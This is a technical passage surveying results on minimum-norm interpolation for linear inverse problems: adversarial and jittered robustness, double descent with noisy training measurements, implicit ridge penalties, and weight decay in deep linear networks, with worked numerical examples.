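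In *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems*, Lerma Pineda and Petersen (2022) extend the factor s/m to curved sets of signals. They prove that some neural networks reduce sufficiently weak Gaussian noise by this factor, up to a constant that depends on how sensitive the true inverse is. They also show that training on randomly perturbed measurements can find such networks. The result is compatible with the worst-case limits because random noise falls mostly in directions in which the signals' measurements do not vary.

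### Giving up exactness

The worst-case limit for XY† assumes that signals can be arbitrarily large. If their size is known, shrinking the output can reduce the damage. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, worked out the best amount of shrinkage for denoising, where A is the identity. Let P be the mean squared length of the signals and N = sσ² the mean squared length of the random noise within the subspace. For Gaussian signals, a large s and ε² < P, the symmetric linear map with the smallest expected worst-case error is αRRᵀ, with

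α = (P − ε√(PN/(P + N − ε²)))/(P + N).

For ε² ≥ P, the best map always returns zero. If there is no random noise and ε² < P, the formula gives α = 1, so the best map is projection onto the subspace, which is XY†. This is because shrinking by α leaves an error of up to (1 − α)√P + αε, which is smallest at α = 1 when ε < √P.

The table compares three maps for P = 1, N = 0.04 and ε = 0.5.

| Map | α | Squared error without perturbation | Squared error with worst perturbation |
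|---|---|---|---|
| XY† | 1 | 0.040 | 0.49 |
| Wiener filter | 0.96 | 0.038 | 0.46 |
| Best worst-case map | 0.85 | 0.051 | 0.42 |

Here the perturbation is half as long as the signal. Even so, the best map improves on XY† by only about 13%, and its ordinary error is a quarter larger than that of XY†.

Krainovic and colleagues also proved that jittering finds this best map if the added noise has the right strength. In the example, the variance of the jitter must be about 3.3 times that of the measurement noise. For other forward matrices, jittering is generally not optimal unless the singular values of AR are equal, because random noise penalizes all the singular values of W, whereas the worst case depends mostly on the largest. The resulting loss was small in their simulations.

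They then trained convolutional networks to denoise photographs, remove blur and reconstruct four-fold accelerated knee scans. For denoising, jittering gave about the same robustness as adversarial training, which searches for a damaging perturbation of each training measurement and trains the network on the perturbed measurement. For the other two tasks, jittering improved robustness, but less than adversarial training did. Jittering takes about as much computation as ordinary training, while adversarial training multiplies that amount by the number of search steps. The jittered networks also tended to produce smoother images, so they may lose some fine detail.

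### Adversarial training can return the same interpolant

For a single matrix, adversarial training sometimes changes nothing. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, studied it for one output, which corresponds to one row w of an inverse map. If xᵢ is the training value for measurement yᵢ and the perturbations have length at most ρ, adversarial training minimizes the average of

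(|xᵢ − wyᵢ| + ρ‖w‖)².

Suppose the training measurements are linearly independent and the minimum-norm row w is their weighted sum with weights cᵢ. Ribeiro and colleagues' theorem then implies that w minimizes the adversarial error exactly when ρ is at most ‖w‖/(n max|cᵢ|).

In a simple example, two training measurements have length 1 and are 0.2 apart. The true signal entry is 0 for both, but label noise changes the recorded values to 1 and −1. The minimum-norm row has length 10, and the threshold for ρ is 0.1, half the distance between the measurements. When ρ is below this threshold, the perturbed measurements can't coincide, so one row can still fit both recorded values, and adversarial training returns the interpolant. But on a new measurement, a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the output by 1, as much as the label noise changed each recorded value.

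The result therefore does not guarantee robustness to new perturbations. Ribeiro and colleagues also bound how much a perturbation can increase the root mean squared error on new data. For the minimum-norm interpolant, the bound simplifies to the perturbation's length times ‖w‖, so robustness still depends on the size of the weights.

### Stored label noise

In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study how large the weights become when overfitting is benign, using the setting of Bartlett and colleagues, in which measurements are exact and training signals are noisy. They prove that the ordinary error of the minimum-norm interpolant can vanish while its error under perturbations of a fixed length grows without bound. This happens if the label-noise variance v is large compared with S/n, where S is the total variance in the weak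 directions.

The condition follows from where the interpolant stores the noise. In the earlier example with ten strong and a million weak directions, the interpolant gives each row a squared length of about 100v. A worst-case perturbation of length 0.1, about 2% of the length of a typical measurement, then adds at least v to the squared error of one signal entry. This is about 90 times the ordinary excess error from label noise.

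The optimality of XY† among exact maps assumes noiseless training signals, so none of this contradicts it. Hao and Zhang note that without label noise, the interpolant is the true map restricted to the span of the training measurements, so it can't amplify a perturbation more than the true map does. Large amplification can then come only from nearly invisible signals, which every accurate map has to amplify. Label noise adds amplification that accuracy does not require. The result also doesn't conflict with that of Ribeiro and colleagues, because adversarial training treats the noisy training values as correct, whereas Hao and Zhang measure errors from the true values.

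A ridge penalty reduces the stored noise but also shrinks the signal. Under further conditions, Hao and Zhang show that no choice of penalty makes both the ordinary and the worst-case error small. For classification, by contrast, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still be nearly optimal under moderate perturbations. One likely reason is that a perturbation harms a classifier only if it changes the predicted class, whereas in reconstruction every change in the output adds to the error.

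### Any close fit to noisy signals

Hao and Zhang's result concerns particular linear maps, so another interpolant might be safer. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved a limit for every method that fits noisy training values closely, including neural networks. They assume that the true function is smooth and that the training inputs fill a unit cube. If a perturbation can move a new input onto a training input, an interpolating method returns that input's training value, noise included. With more training points within reach, an adversary can choose the one with the largest error.

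More data can therefore make an exact fit less robust. In one simulation with a single input and perturbations of up to 0.1, going from 80 to 300 training points raised the worst-case error of an interpolating method from 1.23 to 2.25. For a smoothing method that did not interpolate, the same increase lowered the error from 0.19 to 0.12. Peng and Yang also prove that a fit can avoid this loss of robustness if it is allowed to miss each training value by a large enough multiple of √(log n). The largest noise value among n samples is roughly that size, so such a fit does not have to follow the noise.

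They saw a similar effect in a network that predicted cars' fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the training data, the ordinary error rose by 14%, while the worst-case error more than doubled.

For close fits, the damage stops shrinking with more data once the perturbation size reaches about n^(−1/m), up to constants, where n is the number of training pairs and m is the number of measurements per scan. With 1,000 training pairs, this threshold is 0.001 for one measurement but 0.93 for 100, almost the full width of the cube. A small perturbation of a scan with many measurements will therefore rarely reach a training measurement vector, unless the measurement vectors lie close to a low-dimensional set. The noise stored in a linear interpolant can do damage without any training vector nearby, because the interpolant's weights act on every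 new measurement vector.

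## From 2023: exact fits to noisy training measurements

A laboratory can sometimes obtain clean reference signals, for example by scanning slowly, while the matching fast measurements remain noisy. The training signals X are then exact, and the noise is in the inputs, Y = AX + E, where the entries of E have variance σ². Sonthalia and Nadakuditi (2023), in *Training Data Size Induced Double Descent for Denoising Feedforward Neural Networks*, studied this case because practitioners pre-train networks in a way that is closer to having noisy inputs than noisy outputs. They derived an asymptotically exact formula for the error of denoisers that are linear in their inputs, with signals on a single line (s = 1). As the number of training pairs grows, the error follows a double descent curve, as it does with noisy training signals.

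Kausik and colleagues extended the formula to any fixed s and to targets other than the clean input. Their estimator is the matrix of clean targets times the pseudoinverse of the noisy inputs. Inverse problems with signals in a subspace fit this model if A is one-to-one on the subspace, because then X = R(AR)†AX and the targets are a linear function of the noiseless measurements AX. The estimator is then XY†, as before. With n ≤ m it reproduces every noisy pair exactly, and with n > m it is the least-squares fit.

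For a new signal x with test noise e of variance σ², the expected squared error splits into a bias and a noise term:

E‖x − W(Ax + e)‖² = ‖x − WAx‖² + σ²‖W‖².

With clean training data that span the subspace, the bias is zero and ‖W‖² is as small as it can be with zero bias. Noise in the training measurements affects both terms.

### The theorem

The theorem describes large m and n with a fixed ratio c = m/n, scaled so that mσ² stays constant. It makes three groups of assumptions:

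- The noiseless measurements lie in a subspace of fixed dimension s, smaller than the difference between m and n, and the training data span it.
- The nonzero singular values of AX grow with n at comparable rates, and the sum of their squares grows no faster than n.
- The noise entries are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. Rotating the noise matrix from either side leaves its distribution unchanged, and its singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the usual limit for large random matrices. Gaussian noise meets all these conditions.

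The training signals themselves must be free of noise, but they need not be independent. The test signals can be any signals in the subspace.

Let u₁, …, u_s be the left singular vectors of AX, which are perpendicular directions in the space of measurements. Let qᵢ be the mean square of the noiseless training measurements along uᵢ, and let gᵢ be the squared length of the signal whose noiseless measurement is uᵢ. The sum of the gᵢ is the noise gain of the clean-data map R(AR)†. The theorem gives the following limits.

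| Case | Share of component i that the map loses | Noise gain |
|---|---|---|
| n > m | σ²/(qᵢ + σ²) | 1/(1 − c) times the sum of gᵢqᵢ(qᵢ + cσ²)/(qᵢ + σ²)² |
| m > n | cσ²/(qᵢ + cσ²) | c/(c − 1) times the sum of gᵢqᵢ/(qᵢ + cσ²) |

The formula given here for the noise gain when n > m corrects an apparent misprint in the paper. For s = 1, it agrees with the one Jiping Li and Sonthalia (2025) derived in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* for a more general model.

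When the signal is much stronger than the noise in all s directions, the lost shares are negligible, and the noise gain equals that of the clean-data map times 1/(1 − c) if c < 1, or c/(c − 1) if c > 1. In the setting of Laus and colleagues, with m = 100 and s = 5, XY† had a noise gain of about 5.3 when computed from clean pairs. With 110 noisy pairs, the formula gives about 58.

### The cost compared with the best penalized map

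Kausik and colleagues compare XY† with the map that minimizes the training error averaged over all possible noise. This is the learned Wiener filter for the correct noise level. Both errors vanish as m grows, because σ² shrinks in their scaling, so they divide the excess error of XY† by the error of the Wiener filter. The relative excess tends to

c/(1 − c) for c < 1,

1/(c − 1) for c > 1.

These limits require the squared singular values of AX to sum to at least about n^(1/2+ε) for some positive ε, so that the signal dominates the noise in each of the signal's directions as n grows. For c > 1, the sum must also grow more slowly than n. If it grows in proportion to n, the proof allows an extra constant, which Kausik and colleagues believe is an artefact. Li and Sonthalia's formula supports this belief for s = 1, since it gives 1/(c − 1) without the extra constant.

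The last column of the next table uses their formula for a signal with variance 100σ² along its one direction.

| m/n | Training pairs for m = 1,000 | Relative excess, strong signal | Relative excess, q = 100σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 909 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.85 |

A relative excess of 9 means an error ten times the Wiener filter's. For any fixed m/n other than 1, the excess is finite but not zero, so the overfitting is tempered. It becomes benign only as m/n approaches zero or, if the signal is strong enough, infinity.

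For n > m, the strength of the signal does not affect the relative excess if the new signals have the same covariance as the training signals, because the bias and noise terms then add up to exactly 1/(1 − c) times the Wiener filter's error. For m > n, it has a large effect. At m/n = 100 and q = 100σ², the map loses half of the signal, and the relative excess is about 25 instead of 0.01. Li and Sonthalia show that overfitting is catastrophic if the signal-to-noise ratio q/σ² grows with m/n but more slowly than (m/n)². More measurements per training pair can therefore make an exact fit worse, even far from the peak.

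### Why the error peaks at m = n

In the earlier example with three coordinates, A keeps the first two and every signal is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). Clean pairs give the map that averages the two measurements, with a noise gain of 1.5. Now suppose noise changes the measurements of (1, 1, 1) to (1.1, 1.05) and those of (2, 2, 2) to (2, 1.95). The only matrix that fits both pairs has three rows equal to about (−3.33, 4.44), and its noise gain is about 93. For the measurements (2.3, 1.9) of the signal (2, 2, 2), this matrix gives 0.78 in every coordinate, while the clean-data map gives 2.1.

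This matrix multiplies the average of the two measurements by 1.11 and subtracts 3.9 times their difference. The difference is pure noise, but in these two pairs it happens to correct the noise in the average exactly. In a new measurement, the difference is unrelated to the noise in the average, so the correction only adds noise.

The same thing happens in higher dimensions. Let E₁ be the part of the training noise along the s directions of the noiseless measurements and E₂ the part in the other m − s directions. If the signal is strong, the map is close to R(AR)† on the s directions. An exact fit then requires the rest of the map, W₂, to cancel the noise that remains:

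W₂E₂ = −R(AR)†E₁.

The smallest solution is W₂ = −R(AR)†E₁E₂†. For Gaussian noise and m well above n, its squared norm is about n/(m − n) times the noise gain of R(AR)†. The factor n/(m − n) is the theorem's 1/(c − 1). For n > m, least squares cancels as much of the noise as possible, and the factor is m/(n − m).

With clean training data, W₂ is zero because the data have no component in those m − s directions. With noisy data, the size of W₂ hardly depends on the noise level, because reducing E₁ by a factor of ten reduces E₂ by the same factor. A very small amount of training noise can therefore increase the noise gain as much as a moderate amount. Software that computes a pseudoinverse usually treats singular values below some threshold as zero, which removes the effect if the noise is below the threshold.

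Kausik and colleagues explain the peak through the singular values of E. The training error contains the term ‖WE‖², which penalizes W along each eigenvector of EEᵀ in proportion to its eigenvalue. For m = 100 and n = 110, these eigenvalues average 110σ², but the smallest are only about 0.24σ². The term barely penalizes W in the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, so W becomes large there. When m is far above n, many eigenvalues are exactly zero, but the minimum-norm rule keeps W small in directions the data don't constrain.

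### Repeating the measurements

The Wiener filter is also the limit of XY† as the number of copies of each training signal grows, with fresh noise in each copy. Kausik and colleagues use this to explain why the overfitting is tempered. Adding copies leaves the signal statistics unchanged but drives m/n to zero, whereas the actual training set has a nonzero m/n.

Measuring each signal a finite number of times can lower or raise the error. With m = 1,000 and 500 signals measured once each, the error is about twice that of the Wiener filter. Measuring every signal twice gives 1,000 pairs, where the error peaks. Measuring every signal ten times gives 5,000 pairs and an error 1.25 times the Wiener filter's. Kausik and colleagues tested the theorem by repeating the same 1,000 images with new noise, and the results matched it. They also enlarged the training set by mixing in images from another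 collection.

Jittering, which Genzel and colleagues used, avoids this problem by adding new noise at every pass. Adding noise to the fastMRI knee measurements only once and then fitting XY† would give an error roughly 3.8 times that of the Wiener filter at four-fold acceleration, where m/n is about 0.74, and 1.6 times at eight-fold acceleration. This calculation treats the images as independent and ignores the noise already in the reference images.

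### Tests on photographs

Kausik and colleagues tested the theorem on denoising, where A is the identity. They trained the map on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs of objects, and tested it on 2,500 images each from CIFAR, STL10 (also photographs of objects) and SVHN (images of house numbers). To enforce the subspace assumption, they projected all the images onto the first 25, 50, 100 or 150 principal components of the training images. The predicted error was within 1% of the average error over at least 200 trials.

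All three test collections produced the same peak at m = n. Changing the test images had little effect because, by the theorem, only the bias depends on the test signals, and it is usually much smaller than the noise term, which depends on the map alone. The paper's bound on the effect of a shift within the subspace involves only the means and covariances of the two sets of signals.

In a second test, they added small full-dimensional perturbations to the projected test images, and the measured errors stayed within tight theoretical bounds. When they left the test images unprojected, the predictions had a noticeable error but still followed the shape of the curves. The less-than-1% figure therefore applies to real images that have been projected onto a subspace, so it supports the random-matrix calculation more than the assumption about the images.

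### Input noise as an unintended penalty

The shares in the first table match those lost by a fit to clean data with a penalty λ‖W‖² added to the training error. Such a fit loses a share λ/(nqᵢ + λ) of component i. The share in the theorem corresponds to λ = nσ², the Wiener filter's penalty, when n > m, and to λ = mσ², which is too strong by a factor of m/n, when m > n.

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, proved a result that explains the second case. They added q random inputs of variance λ/q to a regression and showed that, as q grows, the predictions of the minimum-norm fit converge to those of ridge regression with penalty λ. The million weak directions in the earlier example of benign overfitting acted as a penalty for the same reason. In a noisy inverse problem, the m − s directions without signal act like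 the random inputs. Each has variance σ², so when m is much larger than n, together they act as a ridge penalty of about (m − s)σ².

Kobak and colleagues saw the effect when they predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. For five of the ten, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error. When they used only 50 randomly chosen genes, a clearly positive penalty was best. In a simulation with 1,000 correlated inputs and 64 samples, the best penalty was −150, because the weak directions already shrank the estimate too much.

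In such cases, according to *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024), the best explicit penalty is roughly the penalty the problem needs minus the penalty the noise inputs already supply. With m = 1,000 and n = 100, for example, measurement noise supplies a penalty of about 1,000σ², while the Wiener filter uses 100σ².

Near the peak, changing the amount of training noise does little to reduce the test error. Sonthalia and Nadakuditi derived the training noise level that minimizes this error and found that making the training data noisier than the test data can help. For c = 0.9 and a signal variance 100 times that of the test noise, the formulas above give an optimal training noise variance about six times that of the test noise, but using it lowers the error by only 2%. Kausik and colleagues also found that the peak remains when the training noise is optimal.

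### A derivation from effective ranks

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues concerns noisy outputs, but one can derive nearly the same increase in error from it. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) notes that previous work mainly studies whether interpolation is benign for a given input distribution. Here the measurement noise helps determine that distribution. The following derivation assumes Gaussian signals and noise and is not stated in these papers.

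For Gaussian data, the true signal equals the Wiener filter's estimate plus a residual that is independent of the noisy measurements. This residual acts as label noise, and its total variance is the Wiener filter's error. The relative excess therefore has the same formulas, c/(1 − c) and 1/(c − 1), as the harm from label noise when the measurements are uncorrelated.

The covariance of the noisy measurements has s strong directions, with variances qᵢ + σ², and m − s weak ones, all with variance σ². After removal of the strong directions, both effective ranks equal m − s. If m − s is sufficiently larger than n and the signal is strong, the split index is s, and the cost of fitting the residual is, up to constants,

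s/n + n/(m − s)

times the Wiener filter's error. This is small only when m is much larger than n and n is much larger than s.

For s = 5, n = 500 and m = 10,000, the expression gives 0.060, and the theorem of Kausik and colleagues gives 500/9,500, or 0.053. The theorem has no s/n term because it keeps s fixed while n grows. The two agree less well at m = 2n, where the expression gives about 0.5 and the theorem gives 1. But the effective-rank bound holds there only up to constants, if at all.

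For a strong signal, the implicit penalty also removes a share cσ²/q of a component, which adds about (m/n)²σ²/q to the relative excess. In the example with m = 10,000, this increase is 0.04 if q = 10,000σ² but 4 if q = 100σ². So m has to be much larger than n to keep the harm from noise small, but not so large that the penalty removes the signal. This matches the boundary at (m/n)² that Li and Sonthalia found.

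### Peaks with more training pairs than measurements

An explicit penalty can move the peak. Xinyue Li and Sonthalia (2023), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, studied noisy inputs with s = 1 and added λ‖W‖² to the training error. They assumed that the noiseless measurements and the noise have the same average squared length. For large m, the error then has a local maximum at

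n = m + λ/σ².

For example, the peak is at n = 2m when λ = mσ². Simulations with m = 1,000 agreed with the formula for three penalties, with peaks at 1,010, 2,000 and 5,000 pairs.

The penalty is equivalent to adding m artificial training pairs whose signals are zero. Li and Sonthalia attribute the shift to the change these pairs cause in how the targets line up with the singular vectors of the inputs. A penalty large enough to move the peak a long way also nearly removes it. By their formula, the error at the peak is about 5.5 times its value with unlimited data for λ = 0.01mσ², but only 1.21 times for λ = mσ² and 1.06 times for λ = 4mσ².

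The peak can also move without a penalty. In their other example, the outputs are noisy, and a fraction of the input vectors lie along one fixed direction while the rest point in random directions. The vectors on the line together add at most one new direction, so the peak occurs when the number of randomly directed vectors equals m. If half of the inputs lie on the line, this takes 2m training pairs. The peak could move in the same way for an inverse map if many training pairs are near-duplicates, so the number of pairs alone does not show how far a data set is from the peak.

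### Contaminated training data

Real data sometimes contain a few gross errors instead of small errors in every entry. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated gross errors for a single output, which corresponds to one row of an inverse map. The simulations used 50 training samples and 5 to 5,000 inputs, at most 20 of which affected the output. Werner corrupted 10%, 25% or 50% of the training samples by adding 100 to either the output or a tenth of the inputs, left the test data clean, and ran each setting 500 times.

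Corrupting the training inputs hardly changed the error of Werner's minimum-norm fit. This is plausible when there are more inputs than samples, because a corrupted input vector then has a very large norm and small weights are enough to fit its output. The result does not conflict with the theorem of Kausik and colleagues, where most of the error comes from amplified test noise, because Werner's test inputs were not corrupted.

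Corrupted outputs increased the error much more. The error rose steadily until the number of inputs reached 50, then fell. With 5,000 inputs, it was about as large as the error of a fit to clean data, and smaller than the errors of the robust regression methods in the comparison. Werner calls this robustness surprising.

This result is less impressive given how little such a fit learns. With 100 independent inputs per sample, the formula of Hastie and colleagues implies that the minimum-norm fit misses 99% of the signal's variance even on clean data. For Gaussian coefficients, that is an error of about 20. Adding 100 to a tenth of the outputs gives a mean squared label error of 1,000. The fit reduces this by a factor of 99, so the contamination adds only about 10 to the error. When Werner used 200 training samples, the error at 5,000 inputs was larger, as the formula predicts for a smaller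 ratio of inputs to samples.

The recovery also depended on centred inputs. When every input had a mean of 5, the error from corrupted outputs no longer fell below its level with few inputs, probably because the common mean provides one strong direction that the fit can use to reproduce the average shift in the outputs. Subtracting the mean from the measurements and signals before computing XY† would remove that direction, but the corrupted outputs would still bias the estimated mean of the signals.

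## 2025: does a trained deep linear network reach the minimum-norm interpolant?

So far we have computed XY† from a formula. A trained network learns its inverse map by gradient descent, which reaches XY† only under certain conditions. We assume noiseless training pairs unless stated otherwise.

### Gradient descent on a single matrix

For a single matrix W and the training error ½‖WY − X‖², a step of gradient descent with step size η gives

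W(t + 1) = W(t) − η(W(t)Y − X)Yᵀ.

Every row of the correction is a combination of training measurements, so it has no effect on directions perpendicular to all of them. The off-subspace component of the starting matrix, W(0)(I − YY†), therefore never changes. Krogh and Hertz had observed this for a single linear unit. On the span of the training measurements, the error shrinks to zero if an interpolant exists and η is less than 2 divided by the square of Y's largest singular value. Gradient descent then ends at

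XY† + W(0)(I − YY†),

the interpolant closest to the starting matrix. Starting from zero gives XY†.

In one example, the training measurement is (3, 4), its true signal is (1, 2, 2), and the starting matrix has first row (1, 0) and zeros elsewhere. With η = 1/25, one training step reaches an interpolant whose first row is (0.76, −0.32). The first row of XY† is (0.12, 0.16). The difference, (0.64, −0.48), is the part of the starting row perpendicular to (3, 4), and it raises the noise gain from 0.36 to 1. For the noisy measurement (3.4, 3.7), XY† returns the true signal, but the trained matrix returns (1.4, 2, 2).

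The leftover component is much larger with random starting weights. If the entries of W(0) are independent with variance 1/m, a common choice, its expected squared norm is d(m − s)/m. For d = 200, m = 100 and s = 5, this is 190, compared with a noise gain of about 5.3 for XY†. About 97% of the squared error from test noise then comes from the starting weights. Neither longer training nor more training pairs from the same subspace would reduce that part of the error.

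### The first layer of a deep linear network

A single matrix can represent any map that a deep linear network can. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) studies these networks anyway because their training error, as in practical deep learning, is not convex in the weights and has several minima and saddle points. The best solutions are not isolated, because multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves the map unchanged. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) points out that such changes can make the weights arbitrarily large.

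The argument about the off-subspace component still works, but it now applies to the first layer. Let W = W_L···W₁. The gradient of the training error with respect to W₁ is

(W_L···W₂)ᵀ(WY − X)Yᵀ.

The gradient of the data-fitting loss with respect to W₁ has rows that are combinations of training measurements, so gradient steps on this loss never change W₁(I − YY†). The later layers act only on the first layer's output, so if the first layer maps a measurement direction to zero, the whole network does too.

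This suggests an easy way to reach XY† without any penalty, which is to initialize the first layer to zero and the other layers randomly. The first layer can still learn because its gradient depends on the other layers, and its off-subspace component stays at zero. If gradient descent then reaches an exact fit, that fit is XY†. With an ordinary random start, the network instead keeps the off-subspace component W_L···W₂W₁(0)(I − YY†), where W₂, …, W_L are the trained layers.

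Weight decay removes this component. Adding (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²) to the training error gives

W₁(t + 1)(I − YY†) = (1 − ηλ)W₁(t)(I − YY†).

The equation holds exactly at every step, for every depth and width. The component shrinks on a time scale of 1/(ηλ) steps, so halving it takes about 69,000 steps when η = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴.

If the weights stop changing, the component must therefore be zero. Laus and colleagues prove that no global minimum can contain the component, because deleting it lowers the penalty without changing the fit. But weight decay also shrinks the weights that the fit needs, and an iterative method might lose the fit or settle in a poor minimum before the component is gone.

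### Conditions of the theorem

Laus and colleagues prove that this does not happen under the following conditions:

- The training pairs are noiseless, and their signals fill an s-dimensional subspace.
- A changes the squared length of any signal in the subspace by at most a tenth.
- The initial weights are independent Gaussian values, with variance 1/m in the first layer and 1/(width) in the others.
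- The width of the hidden layers is at least of order d·sr(X), times a polynomial in the depth L and in κ.
- The decay strength is λ = γσ_min(X)²√(m/d), for a sufficiently small accuracy parameter γ.

Here σ_min(X) is the smallest nonzero singular value of X, and κ is the largest singular value divided by σ_min(X). The stable rank sr(X) is the squared Frobenius norm of X divided by its squared operator norm. It equals s if the training signals are equally strong in every direction of the subspace, and is smaller otherwise.

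The number of training pairs is not in the list because, with noiseless pairs, gradient descent depends on the signals only through XXᵀ. Laus and colleagues therefore replace the n pairs with s pairs that have the same XXᵀ. For example, a thousand examples from a five-dimensional subspace produce the same sequence of weights as five examples with the same XXᵀ.

The proof also implicitly requires a smaller step size in the later layers than in the first. It rescales the weights so that they all start with variance 1, which changes the steps gradient descent takes but not the training error. In the original weights, this amounts to a step size of η in the first layer and η times m/(width) in all the others. During training, the first layer's off-subspace component then almost disappears while the later layers hardly decay, and the proof relies on this difference. With one common step size,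 the initial weights of all the layers would decay at the same rate, so the proof would need a different argument.

### A short phase and a long one

In the first phase, the training error falls by at least a constant factor per step. Wide random layers roughly preserve relative lengths, so an error in the output produces a gradient large enough to reduce it. The layers keep this property as they train because each moves only a short distance to fit the data, and that distance does not grow with the width, whereas the largest singular values of the rescaled layers do. With the largest permitted step size, η = 1/(Lσ_max(X)²), where σ_max(X) is the largest singular value of X, each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/(32κ²).

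The first phase ends when the relative error ‖WY − X‖/‖X‖ reaches 80γ/L. In the second phase, the error can rise again, but the proof keeps it of order γ. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the off-subspace component. The guarantee holds up to step

T = 2 log(width)/(ηλ),

when the operator norm of the component is at most of order (width)^(−3/2).

The two phases can differ greatly in length. For L = 3, d = 2m, a width of 1,000, κ = 1 and γ = 0.0001, the first phase takes at most about 230 steps and brings the relative error below 0.3%, but T is about 590,000 steps. Someone who watched only the training error would stop after the first phase, with nearly all of the unwanted component remaining.

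Laus and colleagues write that a wider network makes the off-subspace component smaller. In their proof, this is mostly because the number of training steps, T, grows with the logarithm of the width. By step T, weight decay has multiplied the first layer's component by about 1/width². For a fixed number of steps, the bound does not improve with width.

### The distance to XY†

To compare the trained map with XY†, the proof splits the difference into a fitting error and the off-subspace component:

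W − XY† = (WY − X)Y† + W(I − YY†).

The first term has an operator norm of at most ‖WY − X‖ divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of Y. Since A nearly preserves lengths on the subspace, that singular value is close to σ_min(X). The distance from W to XY† in operator norm is therefore at most of order

γκ√sr(X) + (width)^(−3/2).

The trained network can get arbitrarily close to the minimum-norm interpolant if γ is small enough and the network is wide enough. It need not reach the interpolant exactly, because weight decay always shrinks the fit slightly.

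For a new signal x with Gaussian test noise of variance σ² in each measurement, the trained network has an error of at most the distance above times ‖y‖, plus a term of order σ√s. The second term is the error of XY† itself, whose noise gain is close to s. Without weight decay, once the network fits the training data closely, its error is at least of order

σ(√(d(m − s)/m) − √s),

minus a term that shrinks with the training error. Both bounds hold with high probability.

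For d = 200, m = 100 and s = 5, with constants ignored, the error is about 2.2σ with weight decay and at least 11.5σ without. The lower bound subtracts √s because the proof uses the triangle inequality. The noise gain gives a better estimate because the squared norms of XY† and the off-subspace component add. In a wide network without weight decay, the off-subspace component's expected squared norm stays close to its initial value of 190, as with a single matrix. The noise gain is therefore about 195, and the typical error is 14σ, compared with 2.3σ for XY†.

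The factor d/m in these formulas comes from the initial weights. With the variances listed above, the untrained network multiplies the squared length of a measurement vector by d/m on average. Smaller initial weights would leave a smaller component behind, so the gap between 2.3σ and 14σ is specific to this common initialization and does not apply to training without weight decay in general.

### Why depth does not change the target

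Weight decay on one matrix penalizes its squared Frobenius norm. With several layers, it still penalizes the squared Frobenius norm of each layer, but the effect on their product is different. Consider a network of single numbers whose product is w. The sum of their squares is smallest when they all have the same absolute value, |w|^(1/L), and it is then L|w|^(2/L). For matrices, the same calculation applies to each singular value, so the smallest penalty that can produce an inverse map W is λ/2 times

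L(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …),

where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of W. This sum is the Schatten-2/L cost. At depth 1 it is the squared Frobenius norm, and at depth 2 it is twice the nuclear norm. At greater depths it is no longer based on a norm, because the triangle inequality fails, and it favours maps of low rank more and more strongly.

Yet XY† is the minimizer among exact fits at every depth. By the earlier projection argument, each singular value of an interpolant W is at least as large as the corresponding singular value of XY†. If W has a nonzero off-subspace component, its Frobenius norm is larger than that of XY†, so at least one singular value is strictly larger, and so is the objective.

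The smallest cost requires the layers to share the singular values equally. Training with weight decay enforces this wherever the gradient of the penalized error is zero. At such a point, each layer equals −1/λ times its gradient from the data, and comparing neighbouring layers gives

W_{ℓ+1}ᵀW_{ℓ+1} = W_ℓW_ℓᵀ.

Layers with this property are called balanced. Lindsey and Menon (*Regularization implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, 2025) study balancedness with geometric invariant theory, a branch of algebra concerned with symmetries. Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori (*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, 2026) show for more general deep networks that weight decay makes the layers' norms equal and favours low rank at such points.

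Depth matters when the fit is not exact. Suppose the signals lie on a single line, A preserves their length, and X has squared singular value θ². At the global minimum of the penalized error, the network returns each signal multiplied by the factor in this table.

| Signal strength θ²/λ | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.783 |
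| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

For strong signals, all three networks shrink the output by about λ/θ², so they are almost equally close to XY†. The deeper networks discard weak signals completely, which a single matrix never does.

The depths also agree only if the layers are full matrices. In a diagonal network, each layer multiplies every entry by its own weight, so the penalty on the product depends on individual entries instead of singular values. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) proves that gradient descent on such networks ends close to a sparse solution if the initial weights are small enough. With equal initial weights, this is approximately the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. For the pair (3, 4) and (1, 2, 2), training each row of the inverse map this way would lead towards the interpolant that uses only the second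 measurement, which has a higher noise gain than XY†.

### A bad minimum at zero

For a network with at least three layers, weight decay makes the zero network a local minimum for every positive λ, and training can get stuck there. When all the weights are close to zero, their product is much smaller still, so moving them slightly away from zero improves the fit by less than it increases the penalty. The zero network's off-subspace component is zero, as the theory requires, but the network returns zero for every measurement.

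For example, suppose each of three layers is a single number, the network fits the training pair when their product is 1, and λ = 0.01. If all three numbers start at 0.02, gradient descent with small steps raises them until the product is close to 1. If they start at 0.005, the penalty shrinks them to zero.

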